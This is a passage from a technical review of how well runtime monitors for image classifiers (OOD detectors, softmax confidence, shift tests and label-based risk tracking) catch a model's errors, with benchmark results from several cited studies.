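The detector misses the same 80 errors in every row because they all occur on familiar inputs, so the error rate among the answers it accepts is always 10 per cent. In the first row, the error rate falls from 14 per cent without a monitor to 10 per cent with one, but the detector also rejects 140 right answers. In the second row, the error rate falls only from 10.4 to 10 per cent, and the detector rejects 176 right answers.

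When the model's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equal, withholding the flagged inputs is no better than withholding a random fifth of all inputs. So the detector becomes less useful as the model gets better at handling unfamiliar data, even though it still separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. New classes are the most favourable case, because the model gets every flagged input wrong, but the detector still misses more than a quarter of the errors.

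Some models already have error rates on shifted images close to the second row. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compared classifiers on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 36.2 per cent of these images correctly. CLIP models, which learn from varied images paired with text, labelled between 60.6 and 87.7 per cent correctly, so the best had an error rate of 12.3 per cent. Newer models have continued to improve on shifted data. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a 10-point gain over its predecessor on ImageNet-R, using a linear classifier trained on ImageNet.

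Some shifts are hard even for these models. The strongest CLIP model labelled only 59.6 per cent of a collection of sketches correctly, so a flag for sketches would catch many errors. But CLIP's training data are so varied that sketches may be familiar to it. They count as OOD here because the benchmark uses ImageNet as its reference.

### A test with simulated detectors

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect detector would catch. They used three collections of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers, as familiar data. They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. They tested each of the 27 pairings on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total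 of 54 scenarios. Since they knew the source of every image, they could simulate a perfect detector by using that source to label the image as familiar or OOD.

Even for new classes, the simulated detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most scenarios (median recall was below 0.93). Recall was lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision also fell, because the networks still classified many of those images correctly.

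The recall near 0.93 depends heavily on how common the OOD images are. One of the paper's networks gets 6.3 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong. By the formula above, a perfect detector of new classes would catch 94 per cent of that network's errors if half of all inputs came from new classes, but only 14 per cent if one input in a hundred did. A benchmark with many novel images therefore makes novelty detection look more useful than it would be in a system that rarely receives them.

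Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, first by how well they found OOD inputs and then by how well they found errors. The two comparisons ranked the monitors differently. A monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but stood out less at finding OOD inputs. The benefits of ReAct, which clips a network's largest activations before computing a score, were also clearer when the target was errors. Someone who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore easily pick the wrong one for catching errors. For the five monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best F1 in hindsight, so the results don't show how the monitors would compare with thresholds set in advance.

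Outside-the-Box also shows how the choice of target affects a monitor's design. It records the network's features for the training images, draws the smallest box around them and rejects any input that falls outside. If most images of a class have values between 2 and 5 on some feature, a single image at 11 stretches the box to cover everything from 2 to 11. Engineers usually fit the box to all the training images, including any that the network gets wrong. This makes sense for a novelty detector, since those images are familiar too, but not for an error detector, because its box is supposed to mark where the network can be trusted.

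The ResNet misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but many of them were outliers, and outliers determine the size of a box. When Guérin and colleagues fitted the monitor only to correctly classified images, its mean recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean precision stayed at 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 scenarios, and the change requires almost no extra effort. They tested it only on this monitor, which is unusually sensitive to outliers, so other monitors may gain less.

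### Where does the training distribution end?

A perfect novelty detector also needs a definite boundary to detect, and the brightened CIFAR-10 photographs have none, because accuracy falls gradually as they get brighter. Suppose someone brightened one photograph in five and a detector flagged exactly those. It would detect brightening perfectly every time, but its AUROC for errors would be 0.63 at brightness factor 2, 0.76 at factor 3 and 0.81 at factor 4. At the highest factor, it is unclear whether a washed-out picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog".

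The usual convention of counting held-out test images as in-distribution is also hard to justify strictly. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that in high-dimensional data such as images, even ordinary test examples almost never lie within the convex hull of the training set, the set of all weighted averages of training examples. On a strict reading, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

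People also often disagree about whether a photograph shows a new class. Rozumnyi and colleagues selected their 655 photographs from 2,597 that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Their annotators could use reverse image search, descriptions from a language model and lists of easily confused classes. They found a known class in 962 of the other photographs and could not settle the remaining 980. The earlier project had marked 474 of the photographs as definitely outside ImageNet's classes, but 197 of those contained an ImageNet object.

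Collections that researchers treat as far from ImageNet have similar problems. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, examined four traditional ones and found a photograph in one of them that duplicates an ImageNet photograph. They also found that a visual similarity threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ImageNet images accepts between 93.7 and 99.3 per cent of the supposedly foreign images. They caution that this doesn't show how many of the images belong to ImageNet classes. But a detector that disagreed with the benchmark about such images would not always be wrong.

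*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, leaves it to each application to define the distribution. It also defines OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The "cannot" part comes close to error prediction, since it depends on what a particular model gets right. Guérin and colleagues consider a similar definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This removes the ambiguity, but it applies only to whole sets, so a monitor can't use it to decide what to do with a single image.

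They propose dropping the boundary and judging monitors by the errors they catch, which anyone with labelled test data can count. This gives each input a clear target, as long as its correct label is clear. But the proposal doesn't settle which inputs belong in the test, and the formulas show that recall and AUROC both change with the mix of inputs.

### Familiarity as one layer among several

Safety engineers can object that nobody meant a familiarity check to catch every error. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat it as one part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument holds only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. A self-driving car built for Europe leaves this domain when it encounters a Chinese road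 sign. Even within the domain, the car may misread a sign because the training data contain too few examples of it, or because the model failed to learn it despite having enough.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA also has separate monitoring targets for a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

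This is a good reason to keep a familiarity check. Engineers can measure e_in before deployment, but they often can't measure e_out, because they don't know which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. An alarm means that the error rate they measured may no longer apply, which is useful to know even if most of the withheld answers would have been right. But an alarm doesn't mean the answer is wrong, and when there is no alarm, the ordinary error rate still applies. Some other layer has to find the errors on familiar inputs, and good OOD results are little guide to whether it will.

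Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin and Delmas, tested a three-layer monitoring system on a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). The first layer checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approach cone the system was designed for. The second flags images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third compares the network's internal features with boxes fitted to the features from its correct detections.

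The second layer helped when the researchers corrupted the images. Under heavy noise, the network got 82 per cent of images wrong. The image check caught all of these errors, while the internal monitor caught about 6 per cent. But the image check also rejected almost every image under light noise, when the network was still right 68 per cent of the time. Under a medium level of one kind of blur, it caught only about 16 per cent of the errors.

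On 2,212 uncorrupted images of runways that the network had not seen before, layering helped much less. The table restates the results as percentages.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Right answers withheld | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude | 20.5 | 23 | 20 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 19.1 | 20 | 19 | 19.9 |
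| Internal features | 10.6 | 20 | 8 | 18.1 |
| All three | 40.8 | 48 | 39 | 17.7 |

The position check is close to a real example of a perfect detector, because the images are synthetic, so the aircraft's position is known for each one, and the network trained only on images from inside the cone. Yet the network was wrong on 22 per cent of the images outside the cone and 20 per cent of those inside, so the check did little better than rejecting images at random. The check's recall of 0.23 and AUROC of 0.51 almost match the second row of the first table.

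All three layers together caught about half the errors but rejected two-fifths of the images. The internal monitor alone brought the error rate on accepted images nearly as low while rejecting about a quarter as many images. The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones might do more. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still withhold too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

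## What image benchmarks show when scores are judged by errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to catch errors. If so, a fair comparison has to test every kind of confidence score against the same model's errors. Jaeger and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind with their benchmark, FD-Shifts. Softmax scores were the best or close to it on familiar images and under covariate shift. Unfamiliarity scores beat them only on some of the tests with new classes.

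### The FD-Shifts benchmark

FD-Shifts uses six datasets: camera-trap photographs of animals (iWildCam), tissue samples that may contain tumours (CAMELYON), ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad categories (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). For each dataset, Jaeger and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The covariate shifts included new camera sites, a new hospital, unseen subclasses of known categories, and 15 kinds of image corruption at five intensities. For new-class shifts, they left some classes out of training or added images from another dataset to the test set.

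The comparison covered methods that had rarely been tested together. Besides softmax confidence, these included the largest logit, the Mahalanobis distance, and several scores that use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random units switched off. Other methods change the training. ConfidNet, for example, adds a module that learns to predict the probability of the true class.

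The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, of two scores on the vision transformer. Lower is better. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the share of wrong answers differs between rows.

| Training data and test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 86 | 188 |
| iWildCam, new camera sites | 71 | 170 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 63 | 95 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 105 | 159 |
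| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69 | 83 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 456 | 470 |
| SVHN, with left-out digits as new classes | 147 | 124 |
| iWildCam, with left-out species as new classes | 267 | 360 |

Softmax does best in every row where the model could have been right. In the new-class rows, the distance does better on CIFAR-10 images and left-out digits, but slightly worse on house numbers and much worse on left-out animal species.

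The specialised methods also did poorly outside the settings their inventors had tested. On familiar iWildCam photographs, ConfidNet had an AURC of 143 with the convolutional network, against 62 for plain softmax. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC for errors than softmax averaged over dropout runs, but a worse AURC, because dropout had made the classifier more accurate. With the vision transformer, dropout gave the best AURC on familiar tissue samples, but on samples from the new hospital its AURC was 304, nearly five times that of plain softmax.

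The results also cast doubt on splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On left-out animal species, the convolutional network's aleatoric score had an AURC of 175, better than the epistemic score's 218, although in theory the epistemic part should be the better guide to new classes.

### Why the order changes for new classes

Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rejection rule for each task. To catch errors on known classes, a system should accept x when

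max over y of P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c,

where c is the cost of a rejection and an error costs 1. To catch unfamiliar inputs, it should accept x when

p(x | in) / p(x | out) > (1 − π) / π,

where π is the share of inputs that are in-distribution. The first rule depends on how clearly the known classes differ at x, and the second on where x probably came from.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and one feature, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around −2 for one class and around 2 for the other. An input at 0 and an input at 4 are both two units from the nearest class mean, so they have the same Mahalanobis distance score. But the more likely class has a softmax probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4|x|)), which is 0.5 at 0 and almost 1 at 4. If both inputs come from the known classes, the model's answer has a 50% chance of being wrong at 0 and almost no chance of being wrong at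 4. If the input at 4 comes from a new class, the answer is wrong even though its softmax probability is almost 1.

Comparing an input's distances to different classes can still help predict errors. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. In a simplified version that uses the class means, the ratio is 1 for the input at 0 and 3 for the input at 4.

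The two aims can also conflict directly. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tested a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Energy was better than softmax at separating ImageNet photographs from iNaturalist's plants and animals. But the advantage disappeared when only the ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly counted as familiar, with AUROCs of 0.941 for energy and 0.942 for softmax. Energy's lead had come from rating the misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar than softmax did. This raises the score on an OOD benchmark, because those photographs are in-distribution, but it is worse for a user who wants to avoid errors. Energy's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.82, against 0.90 for softmax.

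Zhu and colleagues found the same disadvantage on familiar data. They tested six OOD methods on three networks and two datasets, and in all 36 combinations the method had a worse AURC than ordinary softmax. For example, with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the AURC (again times 1,000) was 9.5 for softmax, 15.1 for energy and 20.8 for ODIN.

The FD-Shifts protocol also contributes to the reversal. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, to keep the focus on new classes. This is reasonable for studying one source of failure, but it removes the errors that distance scores tend to miss. The CIFAR-100 result, 219 against 238, therefore doesn't show that Mahalanobis would leave fewer errors in a system that receives both familiar and new-class images.

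### How rounding handicapped softmax

Jaeger and colleagues found a numerical problem when they tried to save disk space. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so they round a value very close to 1 to exactly 1. In the usual 32-bit format, this happens when the top logit leads the others by more than about 17. Answers with leads of 18 and 30 have the same confidence, so the system can no longer rank them.

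Accurate networks often have leads this large. On CIFAR-10, rounding at 32-bit precision affected 82 per cent of the vision transformer's test images. Switching to 64 bits raised the transformer's AUROC for errors from 0.86 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.89 to 0.94 on BREEDS. Rounding lowered the convolutional networks' AUROC very little, since they were less confident.

An error of this size can change which method scores best. The transformer's AURC on familiar CIFAR-10 images was 3.48 with 32-bit softmax, the default, and 0.95 with 64-bit softmax. The Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48, which is better than the 32-bit result but worse than the 64-bit one. Older comparisons that used a vision transformer may therefore have understated how well softmax performs. Engineers can also reduce the rounding error by dividing all the logits by a constant before applying softmax, which makes the leads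 smaller.

### AURC or AUGRC?

FD-Shifts ranks methods by AURC, which Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, later argued was the wrong choice. AURC can give a better score to a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its own errors. In this example, each system gives ten answers, from most to least confident, and both areas are plain averages over the ten steps.

| System | Ranking | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
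|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | W R R R R R R R R W | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.110 |
| B | R R R W W W R R R R | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.180 |

System A makes fewer errors and has a higher AUROC than System B, but it has a worse AURC because its most confident answer is wrong. AUGRC gives that error less weight and ranks A above B.

On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for errors:

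AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Improving accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC.

The problem also occurs in real data. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the confidence score of Deep Gamblers, which trains a classifier with an option to abstain, with an entropy score based on dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC, but the dropout score had a better AURC because a few of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors were made with high confidence. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so mistakes in the test set can make a model's AURC much worse.

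Neither metric is right for every user. In the example, B is better for an operator who accepts only the top three answers, and A is better at a coverage of one half or more. The metrics also weight all errors equally unless someone specifies a different loss. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that plain accuracy is often a poor measure when some classes are much rarer than others, as tumours might be.

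The choice of metric matters less for the basic comparison of softmax with unfamiliarity scores. When two scores use the same unchanged classifier, the classifier's accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC and the AUROC for errors rank them in the same order. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, softmax also beat energy, ODIN, ReAct and the largest logit by AUROC on every network. The metric can matter more for methods that retrain the classifier, and for methods with close results, such as the top few in FD-Shifts.

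### Adding an unfamiliarity score to softmax

Unfamiliarity scores are most useful when the input is nothing like the training data. Xia and Bouganis set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of the ResNet-50's correct answers, then tested it on images of random noise. Softmax accepted 57 per cent of them, while ViM, which combines energy with a measure of unusual features, accepted 0.3 per cent. But on new classes that resembled the known ones, ViM accepted 80 per cent of the images and softmax 60 per cent. An engineer worried about a broken camera has good reason to use ViM, but probably not as a replacement for softmax.

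Xia and Bouganis designed a method called SIRC to keep the strengths of both. It combines a softmax-based score S₁ with a second score S₂ that measures familiarity from the network's features:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

S₁max is the highest possible value of S₁. The constants are computed from familiar data, with a set three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ and b set to one divided by the standard deviation. If the features are ordinary, the last bracket is close to 1 and SIRC ranks answers almost exactly as softmax does. If they are very unusual, the bracket grows quickly and lowers the combined confidence.

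An answer with a softmax confidence of 0.9 gets a C of −0.1 × 1.05 = −0.105 when S₂ is at its mean. When S₂ is five standard deviations below the mean, C falls to −0.1 × 8.39 = −0.839, about the same as for an ordinary-looking image with a confidence of 0.2. But SIRC can't catch an unfamiliar input if the softmax confidence is exactly 1, because C is then 0 however strange the features are.

SIRC lowered the AUROC for errors by less than 0.002 on three convolutional networks. One version used the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. With the ResNet-50, this version raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 for separating correct answers from random noise, and from 0.93 to 0.96 for separating them from textures. It made no real difference on the similar new classes. When the second score was actively misleading, as on frames from colonoscopy videos, SIRC lost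 almost nothing.

These gains did not carry over to every classifier. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues tested SIRC and many other scores on a mix of familiar and new-class images and counted both kinds of error. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer, DeiT-B, trained on ImageNet. The table shows the AURC times 1,000 for near and far new classes. Its last two rows use separate thresholds for softmax and a second score.

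| Score | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 203 / 368 | 241 / 98 |
| Energy | 206 / 346 | 356 / 214 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 / 465 | 252 / 99 |
| GRAM | 536 / 549 | 488 / 425 |
| SIRC (softmax and feature size) | 199 / 355 | 245 / 102 |
| Softmax with Mahalanobis | 202 / 355 | 226 / 77 |
| Softmax with GRAM | 201 / 313 | 241 / 97 |

SIRC did better than softmax on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet. The paper that introduced SIRC used only convolutional networks in its main experiments, so the transformer may explain the difference.

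GRAM had the worst AURC of all the scores on far classes for CIFAR-100, but it worked better than any other score when paired with softmax. This makes sense if softmax already detects errors on familiar images and the second score only has to recognise foreign ones. However, the last two rows use thresholds chosen in hindsight, which favours the pairs. Li and colleagues also used some OOD images to choose each method's settings.

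Better training sometimes helped more than a second score. SURE+, the paper's own training recipe, combines heavier image augmentation with methods that make the network less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. With softmax alone, it lowered the CIFAR-100 figures from 202 to 173 for near classes and from 368 to 314 for far ones, and raised accuracy from 77.3 to 81.7 per cent. Training with CutMix raised accuracy by half a point but worsened the same figures to 258 and 427, so a small gain in accuracy can come with confidence scores that are much less useful.

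### Checking one model against another

A second model can provide information that the classifier lacks. *Great Models Think Alike* (Deng, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) compares a classifier's features with those of a large pretrained model such as CLIP. The features are not directly comparable because they can differ in length and orientation. So for each test image, the method finds the most similar training images according to each model and measures how well the two lists agree.

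The agreement score is high when the classifier's k nearest neighbours also come early in the other model's list. A neighbour at position i in that list adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, which the method divides by its maximum possible value. With k = 3, neighbours at positions 1, 3 and 5 give an agreement of 0.89, while neighbours at positions 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 give 0.13. The method then uses the agreement to adjust the softmax confidence, without changing the predicted label.

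The table compares the AUROC for errors of plain softmax with that of the adjusted confidence, using two pretrained models.

| Test images | ResNet-50, softmax / adjusted | ViT, softmax / adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.78 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.87 |
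| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.83 |

The improvement on corrupted CIFAR-10 was large only for the weaker classifier. On ImageNet and sketches, the ResNet-50 gained almost nothing. About half of the transformer's gain on ImageNet came from an ordinary rescaling of the logits that didn't use the second model.

Deng and colleagues also found that agreement was most useful when the pretrained model's features were good enough to classify the images with a simple nearest-neighbour rule. In that case, an engineer could use the larger model as the classifier instead. Agreement makes more sense when the smaller classifier has to stay in place, for instance because someone has already certified it. Even then, the monitor has to run the larger model on every input.

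Softmax is a strong default, but some distance and logit scores beat it under covariate shift in the same experiments. TrustScore beat softmax on corrupted CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-50, by 0.82 to 0.78, and energy and the largest logit were slightly better than softmax on corrupted CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, however, TrustScore reached only 0.75 and energy 0.73.

### Video with several inputs

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these findings hold for models that combine several kinds of input. The classifiers recognised human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. The table gives the AURC times 1,000 on familiar test clips.

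| Dataset | Largest logit | Energy | Softmax | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 | 20.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 114.2 | 114.9 | 115.0 | 103.3 |
| HAC | 53.6 | 54.3 | 42.9 | 27.4 |
| Kinetics-600 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 46.3 | 41.9 |

Softmax beat both OOD scores on three datasets, and all three scores were practically tied on EPIC-Kitchens.

The new method, ACR, is based on a pattern in the errors. When the combined prediction was wrong, it was more often less confident than a prediction from the video or the optical flow alone. During training, ACR adds a penalty for each input whose separate confidence exceeds the combined confidence. The model can avoid the penalty by raising the combined confidence, which could make it more confident in its errors, or by lowering the confidence it draws from one input. Liu and colleagues argue that lowering it teaches the model not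 to rely too much on a misleading input. ACR also creates artificial failures by swapping some video features with optical-flow features, and trains the model to treat the result as partly foreign.

After training, the monitor still uses ordinary softmax confidence. On HMDB51, the AUROC for errors rose from 0.88 to 0.92 while accuracy rose by only one point, so most of the improvement probably came from better ranking. ACR also did better than softmax when Liu and colleagues mixed in clips from another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.94. This result suggests that training can improve the softmax score itself, although the earlier benchmarks found that few specialised methods beat softmax.

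### Survival prediction from CT scans

These monitors suit medical imaging because hospitals change scanners and settings over time. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well detectors recognised such changes and how much the changes harmed predictions. The study used CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Its models predicted four outcomes: overall survival, and survival without the cancer returning locally, regionally or in a distant part of the body.

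For each of four scanner settings, such as slice thickness or exposure time, the researchers trained models on scans with the more common values. They then tested the models on 100 held-out scans with those values and 100 with the less common ones. They trained one model for each combination of setting and outcome, and with four outcomes this made 16 models. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will have the event first. Guessing would score 0.5.

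All 16 models had a lower C-index on the unfamiliar scans, by between 0.001 and 0.299. Standard detectors did little to identify those scans. Averaged over the four settings, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliarity was 0.50 to 0.55 for softmax, depending on the outcome, and 0.41 to 0.45 for energy. Energy tended to rank the scans backwards because a survival model's logits describe risk over time, so a large logit doesn't mean that the input is familiar. The logits were typically more negative on familiar scans, which made those scans look unfamiliar by the energy score.

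Zhao and colleagues proposed HazardDev, a score that adds up the differences between a patient's predicted risk in each time interval and the average risk in the training data. It did somewhat better, with average AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59. But positive and negative differences can cancel out, and a very ill patient will get a high score even if the scan is ordinary.

Better detection was not reliably associated with greater harm. Across the 16 models, HazardDev's AUROC had a correlation of 0.26 with the fall in the C-index and a rank correlation of 0.05. This is weak evidence about unfamiliarity scores in general, because HazardDev was not a good detector and the measurements of harm were noisy. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, so a test set of 100 would contain about six.

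The harm from a change in the images can depend heavily on the task. When exposure time changed, HazardDev had similar AUROCs for the overall-survival model (0.62) and the distant-recurrence model (0.65), but the C-index fell by 0.04 for the first model and by 0.30 for the second.

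## Shifts in a whole dataset and drops in accuracy

Most of the monitors described so far score one input at a time and withhold one answer when they raise an alarm. Engineers can also compare a recent batch of a deployed model's inputs with the original data. An alarm about a batch calls for a more drastic response, such as retraining the model or taking it out of service. Pooling many inputs makes small changes easier to detect, but a change in the inputs doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

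### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of running such tests on images. The version that worked best overall uses the classifier's own outputs, in four steps:

1. Run a set of held-out familiar images and a batch of new images through the classifier and record the softmax probabilities. With ten classes, each image becomes ten numbers.
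2. For each class, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|. Here F(z) is the share of images whose probability for that class is at most z. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
3. Convert each gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.
4. Report a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005. Dividing by ten, known as the Bonferroni correction, allows for the ten separate chances of a false alarm.

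The gap needed for a significant result shrinks as the number of images grows. With n images in each dataset, it is about 1.73 × √(2/n), which is 0.24 for 100 images and 0.024 for 10,000. A true gap of 0.03 will usually be missed with 100 images and often detected with 10,000, although its effect on accuracy is the same in both cases. When Rabanser and colleagues slightly rotated, moved and enlarged images, the detection rate rose from zero with ten images to 93 per cent with 10,000.

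Some of the detected shifts were harmless. One classifier learned to recognise 100 objects photographed from one half of the possible angles. When the photographs came from the other half, the test correctly detected a shift, but accuracy didn't fall. The test even detected a harmless shift in the standard split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

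To judge whether a shift has harmed accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues suggested training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then labelling the images it most confidently identifies as new and checking the original model's accuracy on those. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. But it tests the model on the most unusual images, so it may overstate the drop in accuracy on the rest.

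### Tracking the error rate with a few labels

If some correct labels arrive after deployment, a monitor can track errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute an upper bound U on the model's original error rate and a lower bound L_t on its average error rate over the first t labelled inputs since deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when

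L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. Suppose the model got 10 per cent of its original test set wrong, the margin for sampling error is 2.5 points, and ε is 5 points. The alarm sounds once the lower bound exceeds 17.5 per cent.

An ordinary confidence bound is designed to be checked once. If an operator checks it after every input, a false alarm becomes much more likely than intended. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. With a tolerance of 10 points, their monitor consistently raised alarms for only one of the corruptions they applied to MNIST digits. That corruption moved the digit within the image, and to a person it is arguably the mildest of them.

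The monitor tracks an average over the whole deployment, so it responds slowly if the data drift late on. If the error rate is 10 per cent for 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 30 per cent, the average takes another 600 inputs to reach 17.5 per cent, and the lower bound takes longer.

Labels are often scarce, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements them with labels from a second model. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 18 per cent of the unlabelled inputs. On the inputs with true labels, the deployed model is wrong 15 per cent of the time but disagrees with the second model only 12 per cent of the time. The disagreement rate therefore understates the error rate by about 3 points, and adding these to the 18 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 21 per cent.

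They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise, using one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor using only the true labels. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the test. The improvement was similar for a language model that began receiving harder questions. Its error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the monitor using only true labels. These delays are long given that the image monitors were allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen them.

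### Training models to disagree

Other tests are designed to detect harmful shifts without new labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which trains extra classifiers to match the training labels while contradicting the deployed model on the new inputs. This is difficult when the training data strongly determine the answers to the new inputs. If the extra classifiers can easily do both, the training data give little reason to trust the deployed model on those inputs.

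The training loss gives each new input a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs, so contradicting the deployed model on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right. Detectron repeats the procedure on batches of familiar data, and raises an alarm if disagreement is higher on the new batch than on 95 per cent of the familiar ones.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a later method that avoids the retraining and doesn't require keeping the training data. D3M gives the classifier a Bayesian last layer, draws many sets of predictions from it, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average prediction. The table shows how often four tests detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

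| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Tissue samples, 10 / 50 | Heart disease, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on softmax outputs | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.66 |
| Detectron | 0.37 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.82 |
| D3M | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 0.69 |

CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. The softmax and distance tests almost always missed this shift, so accuracy may have dropped even when a test detects no change in the inputs. The comparison slightly favours D3M, which was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, while the figures for the other tests match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5 per cent.

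A test that detects most harmful shifts may also raise alarms on harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues measured false alarms on unshifted data, and they proved that enough disagreement implies a shift, but not that it implies errors. Nguyen and colleagues also tested harmless shifts, using hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, its performance fell and D3M detected the shift. Like other disagreement scores, D3M can miss errors that all the models share.

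### Estimating accuracy without labels

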